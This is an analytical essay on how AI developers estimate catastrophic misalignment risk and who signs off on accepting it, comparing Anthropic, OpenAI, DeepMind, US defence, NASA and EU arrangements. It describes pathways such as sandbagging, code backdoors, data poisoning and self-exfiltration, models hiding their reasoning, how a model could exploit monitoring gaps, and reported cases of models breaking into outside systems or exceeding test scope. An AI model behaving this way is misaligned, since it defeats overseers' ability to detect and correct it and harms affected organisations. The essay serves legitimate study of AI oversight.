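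Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a long argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument is structured like a probability calculation but uses words in place of most of the numbers. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company doesn't plan to release Model 2.

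Anthropic considers eight pathways by which a model could raise the risk of a catastrophe:

1. It holds back effort across safety research in general.
2. It undermines particular safety research.
3. It hides backdoors in code that would help later misaligned models.
4. It poisons the data used to train later models.
5. It copies itself to outside computers and operates there on its own.
6. It keeps an unauthorised copy running inside Anthropic.
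7. It undermines research at other well-resourced AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

The argument then divides misalignment that arises without anyone intending it into three kinds. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would show up across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it needs conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

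Expected harm = P(it occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of the harm left after mitigation

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share of harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm together | Included in the previous column | Low |

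To cover what the table leaves out, Anthropic argues that the eight pathways are sufficient. It also argues that the risk of somebody deliberately engineering misalignment is low, because that person would need both the skill to evade detection and a motive for causing a catastrophe.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if somebody can measure the terms. Verbal ratings make this harder because words can't be multiplied. Two "low" probabilities multiply to 1 in 100 if low means 1 in 10, and to 1 in a million if it means 1 in 1,000. Addition is also a problem because a total can't be smaller than its largest part. If the risk from engineered misalignment is low, the total risk can't be very low, however good the other arguments are.

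In February, Anthropic rated the risk very low. In April, it kept that rating for Claude Mythos Preview but thought the risk was higher than for previous models. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they were doing. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, including OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. That breach made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would be as easy to spot as it had been in models the company had misaligned on purpose.

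Anthropic presented the August change as a precaution in response to greater uncertainty. Mowshowitz quoted the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating. He strongly disagreed, partly because of the addition problem, and was inclined to call the risk medium.

Uncertainty is a sound reason to raise a risk rating. Suppose a company is 90 per cent confident that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but allows a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900, which is about 11 times the company's main estimate.

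### One claim behind several

Most of Anthropic's argument depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which it defines as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight the company relies on. As evidence, it cites tests in which models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing the right moment to misbehave.

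A clean test is good evidence only if that claim is true, because a severely misaligned model that couldn't hide its misalignment would probably have shown it. Otherwise, clean tests and clean monitoring logs would both be weak evidence, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail. Anthropic's list of its argument's limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that they recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

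A safety engineer would treat strong covert capabilities as a possible source of common-cause failure. Suppose three barriers stand between a misaligned model and a catastrophe: testing before use, automated monitoring, and staff review. Each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has covert capabilities strong enough to get past all three. The probability that they all fail becomes:

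0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

This is 51 times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. If the company made every barrier ten times more reliable, the total would still be about 0.05, but evidence that halved the chance of strong covert capabilities would cut the total nearly in half. In this example, research on whether models can deceive their overseers is far more useful than another monitor of the same kind.

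The shared cause also affects Anthropic's claim that it would probably mitigate harm from misaligned models used inside the company. Anthropic reasons that a model would usually have to try several times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, and staff would notice at least one and respond. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, and a monitor covers a quarter of them and flags half of those it covers. Each attempt then has a 12.5 per cent chance of detection, and the chance that all 20 go undetected is 0.875^20, or about 7 per cent. But if the model can tell which quarter the monitor covers, it can avoid detection however many attempts it makes.

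Anthropic's real monitoring is more elaborate, but its coverage is uneven. One monitor checks the output of most internal users, with complete coverage of the most common agent tools. Another checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions that models take through the most common coding tools. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, though in two of the company's trials it also discarded most of the genuine cases. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. When staff asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, their answers didn't include these. That is mildly reassuring, although a model with covert capabilities might also have withheld them.

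Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but he objects to how heavily Anthropic relies on it. The company didn't notice that models had unintended internet access during some of its tests until events at OpenAI prompted a search. Staff who missed behaviour that no model was trying to hide can't be very confident of catching deliberately hidden behaviour. He also rejects the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to mitigate pervasive misalignment it didn't know about, because such misalignment would already have escaped its tests and monitors. He points out that good defences against the eight pathways Anthropic has listed are weak evidence about a pathway it hasn't listed.

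Outside reviewers can check only what they have access to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of the report for their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Reviewers with only the text can check whether the conclusion follows from the claim about covert capabilities, but they would need the models and the logs to check the claim itself.

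### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research had a more basic weakness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because models had become too good for most of the company's tests of autonomy. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and a miscounted answer. METR's earlier research had shown that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

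A sample of 16 employees can't support a claim about rare events. Even if all 16 had said that a model couldn't do their work, the result would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to 17 per cent of similar employees thinking that it could. The employees also gave opinions about the model's usefulness, which are several steps removed from the probability of a catastrophe.

METR judged the evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on that evidence alone. It was reassured by its own evaluations and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer finer answer options, and look for indicators that would change earlier.

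Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR also used some from an earlier review. Even so, METR could only accept or reject the verbal rating as a whole. If Anthropic had published a numerical estimate and shown how much the survey contributed to it, METR could have replaced the survey's contribution and recalculated the estimate.

### Building an estimate from parts

SaferAI has tried to make such estimates for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to combine the failure rates of many parts. Analysts break a scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that each tactic works, and the damage from a successful attack.

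They first estimate these figures for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they choose indicators of a model's ability, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how a given score would change each figure. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each figure from the experts' ranges and combines the values. This produces a spread of possible totals.

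In an invented example, a ransomware attack succeeds only if four tactics all work. Each works half the time, so the probability of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 per cent. If a new model raises the success rate of two tactics to 60 per cent, the probability rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 9 per cent.

| Figure | Without AI | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
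| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.25% | 9% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $62.5 million | $162 million |

No single figure rises by more than half, but the expected damage becomes 2.6 times as large. The breakdown also lets people see which assumptions they disagree about. An expert who expected 60 attacks per group would estimate the damage at $648 million, and the whole difference would come from that one assumption, which the next year's crime figures might help to settle.

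Uncertainty grows quickly when estimates are multiplied, however. If the experts know each of the four figures only to within a factor of three in either direction, and their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine in either direction. If they are too optimistic about all four, the product could be wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. Close agreement among several experts would not reveal this, because they may all have read the same few reports.

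SaferAI applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), using Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, as indicators. The researchers arranged the figures in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, so that the simulation didn't have to treat them all as independent. They calculated the proportional increase in expected harm and how much of it came from each figure and each tactic. They also analysed which figures contributed most to the uncertainty, which is a good guide to what to measure next.

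The researchers had language models produce some of the estimates to save time, and compared them with human experts' estimates. Agreement would be somewhat reassuring, but both the models and the experts may rely on the same published sources. The benchmarks will also stop being useful as indicators once new models solve nearly every exercise.

Cyberattacks are a favourable case because ordinary ones are common, so analysts have some data for estimating the risk without AI. For an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes control, the experts would have to estimate nearly every figure from their own judgement. The same simulation would still produce a result, but with much less evidence behind it.

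### The demand for a number anyway

Some critics think developers should publish estimates even for dangers of that kind. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five frameworks, the newest from early 2025, and found that none included a process for estimating any probabilities. They wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, but the views are their own.

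Collman and colleagues want a framework to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance of failing to detect it, the chance of having no adequate safeguard, and the risk that remains after all safeguards. If the first two chances are 5 per cent each, the third is 10 per cent, and all three are independent, the chance that at least one of these failures occurs is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 19 per cent. Such a failure need not lead to a catastrophe, but a company that treated each chance as negligible would miss a substantial weakness in its plan.

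Collman and colleagues argue that the frameworks' wording conceals uncertainty. Google DeepMind, for example, described safeguards for models "reaching" a critical capability level. They would insert "assessed as" before "reaching", because a test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. They make a similar complaint about Anthropic, which promised a compelling case that it wasn't overlooking any substantial threat. In the same policy, the company left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues would accept an argument that the risk was below a stated percentage, but a lack of understanding isn't evidence that a risk is small.

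They propose stating a number, even a guess, and revising it as knowledge improves. They cite NASA, which frequently publishes its estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. They suspect that AI companies avoid doing so because an honest estimate would alarm investors and governments.

Some of this criticism is out of date. OpenAI has replaced the 2023 framework that Collman and colleagues examined, and Anthropic now publishes ratings of remaining risk, with rough probabilities for some steps towards a novel weapon. Neither company has adopted the paper's main proposal, an estimate of total risk that includes dangers nobody has identified. It isn't clear that anyone could make such an estimate well calibrated. Collman and colleagues say themselves that frontier AI may produce outcomes nobody could have expected, and forecasters can't practise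 on those. They would answer that an honest estimate has a very wide range when understanding is poor. The same standard ought to apply to their view that building superintelligence at the present level of understanding would most likely end in disaster, for which they also give no calculation.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers more generally, using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, had warned against the 1986 launch that killed its crew, and they had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and they can't avoid this by declining to decide, because doing nothing also has consequences. That is a good argument for using rough estimates when somebody has to choose, but it doesn't make the estimates more precise.

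### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Very small estimates have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made an arithmetical mistake. If A means that the argument is sound, the full probability of a catastrophe is:

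P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the total risk. This is a thousand times the original estimate, and refining the original calculation wouldn't lower it.

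Ord and colleagues tested the idea on safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Even if the chance of a flaw in such an estimate were only one in a million, and the chance of disaster given the flaw were one in a billion, the risk would be 10^−15, which is still tiny but at least 10^25 times larger than the original figure.

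An estimate of the risk can't be lower than the chance that the argument behind it is flawed multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if it is, so a flawed argument doesn't by itself mean that the danger is large. METR found serious problems in Anthropic's February argument about automated research and still thought the risk was very low. A second argument can lower this limit. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two arguments that both assume a model can't hide its intentions aren't independent, so the second lowers the limit much less.

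Developers have little basis for saying how often their safety arguments contain serious flaws. They could start to estimate this by recording how often reviewers or later events overturn their ratings. If one rating in ten reports had been overturned, a company could hardly justify claiming that its next argument had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since anyone can imagine a small chance that an argument is flawed and an enormous disaster that would follow. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that it isn't relevant to AI, because people in the field give probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. That answer works only if those people have good grounds for their figures. It still puts the burden on a developer that claims a very low risk to explain why its argument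 is reliable enough to support the claim.

### What anyone can measure now

Some failures of AI models are frequent enough to count, but the rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved, so the four cases had a common cause.

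Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. That search had missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth case in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. Four cases in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower than the first. Both rates are correct, but the second is lower because the wider search included many transcripts in which the model had no chance to break into anything.

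A different test produced a much higher rate. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate for this test could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 per cent. This rate can't be used to estimate how often the same model oversteps its limits in everyday work, such as helping someone with a spreadsheet.

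| Quantity | Measurable in late 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model oversteps its limits in a given test | Yes | Applies to that model and that test |
| Share of a fixed set of attacks that a filter stops | Yes | Attackers will try others |
| Share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor catches | Yes | Real misbehaviour may look different |
| How much a model improves people's success at a task | Partly | Harmless tasks must stand in for dangerous ones |
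| Number and cost of ordinary cyberattacks | Partly | Victims don't report all of them |
| Number of people who would attempt a biological attack | No | Few past cases, and intentions change |
| Whether a model can hide its abilities or aims | No | A model that hid them well would pass the test |
| Yearly probability of an AI catastrophe | No | Depends on the unmeasured quantities and on unlisted dangers |

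Measurements from the top half of the table can refute a low estimate more easily than they can confirm one. If a developer had claimed that Mythos 5 would overstep its limits in fewer than 1 per cent of runs like the institute's, nine cases in 43 would have been overwhelming evidence against the claim. To confirm a rate below one in a million, the institute would have needed about three million runs with no such case, and Anthropic would probably have replaced the model before the runs were finished.

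## Who should accept the risk

When nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe, someone has to judge whether to go ahead. Defence policy assigns that decision to an official of a certain rank, while AI developers choose their own decision-makers. Who decides matters because a person who has promised a launch date may read the same evidence differently from one who has to protect the people at risk.

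### Acceptance by rank in US defence

The ranks come from *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering defence systems. The department now uses the name Department of War, and its official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, showed no change to this one by the end of August 2026.

| Risk level | Official who accepts the risk | User representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a whole service, or the defence acquisition executive | Must concur |
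| Serious | Program executive officer or equivalent, who oversees a group of programs | Must concur |
| Medium or Low | Program manager | Takes part |

The lead systems engineer must document each acceptance before exposure to the hazard begins. The user representative represents the command whose people will work with the system. Gill, a consultant, explained in 2012 that the representative should be about as senior as the accepting official, who may still refuse a risk the users are willing to take. A Serious or High risk can therefore be accepted only if both agree.

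Suppose the agency with the battery hazard belonged to a military service. During the field trial with the old chargers, the code was 1C, a High risk, so the component acquisition executive would have had to accept it. With the new chargers the code was 1D, and a program executive officer could have accepted it. The small trial needed approval from a more senior official than full use did because the required rank depends on the level of risk, not the size of the event.

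If an accident later shows that a risk is higher than people thought, the program must have the risk accepted again or ground the fleet. Gill said users generally find grounding unacceptable because they have missions to carry out. Gill advised accepting the higher risk only for a stated time, within which the program must find the money and fix the fault, and giving operators new warnings and training at once. An AI company that finds that a filter has failed on a model with millions of users could set itself a similar deadline.

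It is also easy to find out later who accepted a risk and why. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, reproduces the rule that the government must keep the documents supporting each risk acceptance for the life of the system.

Defence officials who sign for risks are less independent than this careful record might suggest. In November 2025, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers, and called each one the "single accountable official" (Lopez, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, 2026). One aim of the reform is to get equipment to the armed forces as quickly as possible. The Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) put the change into effect on 4 July and, with some exceptions, gave these executives authority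 to decide whether a program moves to its next stage. The person who accepts a Serious risk may therefore also have to deliver the system quickly. The user representative provides some counterweight, but does not speak for the people who live beside the base.

### NASA's separate signatures

NASA divides the decision to accept a risk among people with different interests. The program manager accepts the risk. Technical authorities, who are engineers, safety specialists and medical officers outside the program's chain of command, must concur on the technical merits. When human safety is at stake, the people who would be in danger must also consent, directly or through an official spokesperson. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), in force until April 2027, has a section on what each person is accountable for when the agency accepts a risk.

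The technical authorities are independent largely because of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003. The board that investigated the accident recommended an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or program cost. An engineer who won't be penalized for a late launch is freer to say that a launch isn't safe.

Consent is harder to obtain for AI risks than for spaceflight. A shuttle crew was small, knew a good deal about the vehicle and could decline to fly. The people an engineered pandemic would kill can't be asked individually, and most will never have used the model. NASA has a milder version of this problem with people on the ground near a launch, and limits their risk through safety rules. For AI, the nearest equivalent to individual consent would be approval by a legislature or public agency acting for everyone else.

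### Who decides at the developers

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives the final decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff specialists first assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two decision-makers receive the draft and the criticisms, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to proceed with any development or release that depends on it. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that the company set up to keep it to its public mission.

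The board and the Trust must also approve a decision only if marginal risk plays a major role in it, meaning that Anthropic justifies its model partly by the dangers that other developers' models already pose. Extra scrutiny is sensible here because a company under pressure will find it easy to believe that its rivals are just as dangerous. But the defence rule sends a decision to a higher authority when the risk is greater, whereas Anthropic's policy does so when the company uses a particular argument. If the two executives thought a large risk worth taking for the benefits alone, they would not need anyone else's agreement under the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls about what the policy means, presumably including whether marginal risk played a major role.

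The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* used to rate GPT-6 Astra gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee. That decision explicitly includes accepting residual risk, so OpenAI comes closer than its competitors to the defence idea of a risk acceptance authority. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board, which has a Safety and Security Committee, can reverse the decision. The September 2026 guidelines for training are stricter in one respect, because any of several senior leaders can veto a training run.

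Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, when a model has reached a critical capability level, an internal governance body decides whether the safety case is good enough for release. The framework names no single person to accept the risk. A committee can bring more expertise than one executive, but each member can later blame the others.

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice agree to divide responsibility for systemic risk four ways. Some people in the company oversee the risk, others manage it, others support and monitor the managers, and an assurance function checks the whole arrangement. The company chooses who fills these roles. The EU's AI Office gets a report on each model but doesn't approve the model before release, so the company still accepts the risk on behalf of everyone exposed to it.

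### The arrangements compared

Formal authority to refuse a risk is of little use to a signer who never hears the reasons for refusing. The presidential commission on the 1986 *Challenger* accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that the contractor had at first advised in writing against launching, or that its engineers still objected. The table therefore covers whether the signer sees the dissent, along with independence and accountability.

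| Arrangement | Named signer | Independent of schedule and revenue | Sees the dissent | Can refuse | Answers for it later | Voice for people exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence | Yes, by rank | No | Partly, through the user representative and the hazard record | Yes | Yes, through a permanent record | Users only |
| NASA | Yes | Technical authorities are | Yes, from the technical authorities | Yes, each party | Yes | Crew; the public through safety rules |
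| Anthropic | Yes, two executives | No; the Trust is more so | Yes, written internal criticism | Yes | To the board, the Trust and readers of Risk Reports | At most the Trust |
| OpenAI | Yes, chief executive or designee | No | Safety group's advice; a dissent report for training runs | Yes | To the board | None |
| Google DeepMind | A body | No | It reviews a safety case | Yes | Within Google | None |
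| EU Code | Roles that the company fills | Partly, through the assurance function | Depends on the company | Yes | To the AI Office | AI Office, without prior approval |

Anthropic does well on dissent because it promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could notice that the public version leaves out something important. Every arrangement in the table also lets someone refuse the risk. The developers fall short on independence because their signers run or work for the business that profits from the release. They also fall short on representing the people exposed to the risk.

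Accountability after the fact also becomes less adequate as the possible harm grows. An official who wrongly accepts the battery risk can lose their career over one fire. If a catastrophe cost trillions of dollars, no penalty on a chief executive or company would come close to the harm, so the safeguards have to be in place before anyone signs to accept the risk.

### What an honest executive would leave out

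The case for letting the company decide is that its own staff know the model best. They have the logs, know which tests were rushed, and can stop a training run within hours. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that a company can influence others by example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice.

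The difficulty is incentives, and it would remain even if every executive were honest. Suppose that releasing a model six weeks early would earn a company $500 million but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, say $1 trillion.

| | For the company | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $500 million | $500 million |
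| Expected loss | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Balance | $400 million gain | $500 million loss |

An executive who does this calculation correctly for the company will sign, even though they would refuse if they did it for the world. Better evaluations wouldn't change this, because both calculations already use the same facts about the model. Greater legal liability wouldn't either, because in this example a catastrophe already costs the company everything it is worth.

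An outsider can be biased the other way, toward caution. If customers would gain another $2 billion from having the model six weeks earlier, releasing it then produces a net gain of $1.5 billion and is the right decision. But an official who gets the blame for a disaster and no credit for a useful product might still refuse to allow it.

### Anthropic's November pause

Anthropic recently gave some evidence that an internal decision-maker will accept a delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. He also announced that it had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model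 pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that customers kept the models they already had.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in pretraining. He wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. The company may also extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

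Anthropic's pause counts in favour of internal sign-off, because its policy did not require it to stop, even though it had determined 20 days earlier that it had met its automated-research threshold. OpenAI's comparable pause in the summer was forced on it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach of Hugging Face had made the company stop training its models.

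But the pause was a fairly easy test of whether a company will put safety before revenue. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so Amodei did not have to defend the decision to angry shareholders that day. The training delay is also smaller than it sounds. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, the company has continued its smaller-scale research and expects to make up some, though far from all, of the lost time.

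Anthropic also decides when the delay ends. Its announcement didn't commit it to passing any particular security test before pretraining starts, and no outsider has to agree that the work is finished.Keeping to the delay would be harder if the work were unfinished in January and a competitor had just released a better model.

### OpenAI's dismissals

Anyone who formally accepts a risk, inside the company or outside it, relies on staff to report what they know. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how safe it is for staff to do that.

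OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both accounts in the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarises press reports that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not say what the information was.

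The researchers denied mishandling anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI relies on the first two to question its decisions about risk.

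Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company is entitled to protect secrets, and some information about an AI system would help attackers if it leaked. But an employer who wanted to punish awkward candour would probably call it a breach of confidentiality.

The effect on colleagues is the same whoever is right. The three said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who can't tell what the three did wrong will probably share less with an outside reviewer than the rules allow. The news broke on 1 October, three days after OpenAI published guidelines under which an employee from another team writes a dissent report on each training run. That employee now has reason to wonder how much dissent the company wants.

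A developer could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, on what staff may tell the reviewers, and by letting somebody outside management rule on disputed cases. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose between recipients. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient is a board member. The company promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. But the reporting process covers breaches of the policy, so someone who thinks the policy itself is bad would have to use another route.

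### Outside reviewers without a veto

Outside reviewers don't profit from the release and can tell the public what they think. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, described earlier, found weak arguments that the company had missed or let through. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer and can ask for a review that the policy doesn't otherwise require.

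A review under this policy usually comes too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, which is normally after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic then asks for published comments within 30 days. The models may have been in use for months by then, so a critical review can't prevent exposure to their risks, though it can embarrass the company. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

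Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could shorten the delay because they could see a failed test on the day it happened. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with some. The evaluators would still have no power to stop a release, and after months among the staff they might come to share the staff's view of what is normal.

The US government is also pressing developers to bring in auditors. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so for the first month an auditor may have little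 to check a company against except its own promises.

An audit of that kind is narrower in scope than a risk acceptance. Anthropic already plans a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, and states that the check won't cover the substance of its decisions. A company could follow all its procedures, pass the check, and still release a model recklessly. For an auditor to act as a signer, the company would have to agree in advance not to release a model without the auditor's consent. It would also need a rule for choosing auditors that stopped it from replacing a strict one with a lenient one.

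### Approval by government

A government can bind every developer at once. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments on the grounds that a careful company would lose its place to careless ones. That reason no longer applies if no developer may release a model without approval. An elected government also has a better claim than any company to accept a risk on the public's behalf.

Amodei has moved towards this view. In June 2026 he called for AI to be tested and audited like cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his November essay, he proposes letting agencies block both the training and the release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.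 He also calls for mandatory risk assessments and for testing by agencies, independent organisations or both. He wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas.

He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. This would give an outside signer time to work. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took 11 weeks (77 days), which would fit within 90 days but not 60. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, less than half the time it gives reviewers to comment on a Risk Report. Its own staff may notice an obvious problem in that time, but an outsider could hardly investigate one.

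The US government already has a weaker arrangement. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes an executive order that asks companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The government has also restricted a model after its developer released it, as the newsletter's title indicates. The order divides testing among several national security organisations, which brings in more expertise but makes it less clear who would answer for a bad decision. A request tied to general release also comes too late to address dangers inside the company. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, when no release was awaiting approval.

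Sceptics can point out that government approval is only as reliable as the people who do the checking. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees, partly because they knew the aircraft better than the FAA's inspectors did. An AI agency would face a worse shortage of expertise, since it would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. If it relied on the developer's tests and explanations, its approval would give the company's judgement more authority but add little independent judgement. Large developers might also be able to afford expensive rules more easily than their smaller rivals, which is a reason for caution when the chief executive of a large developer proposes them.

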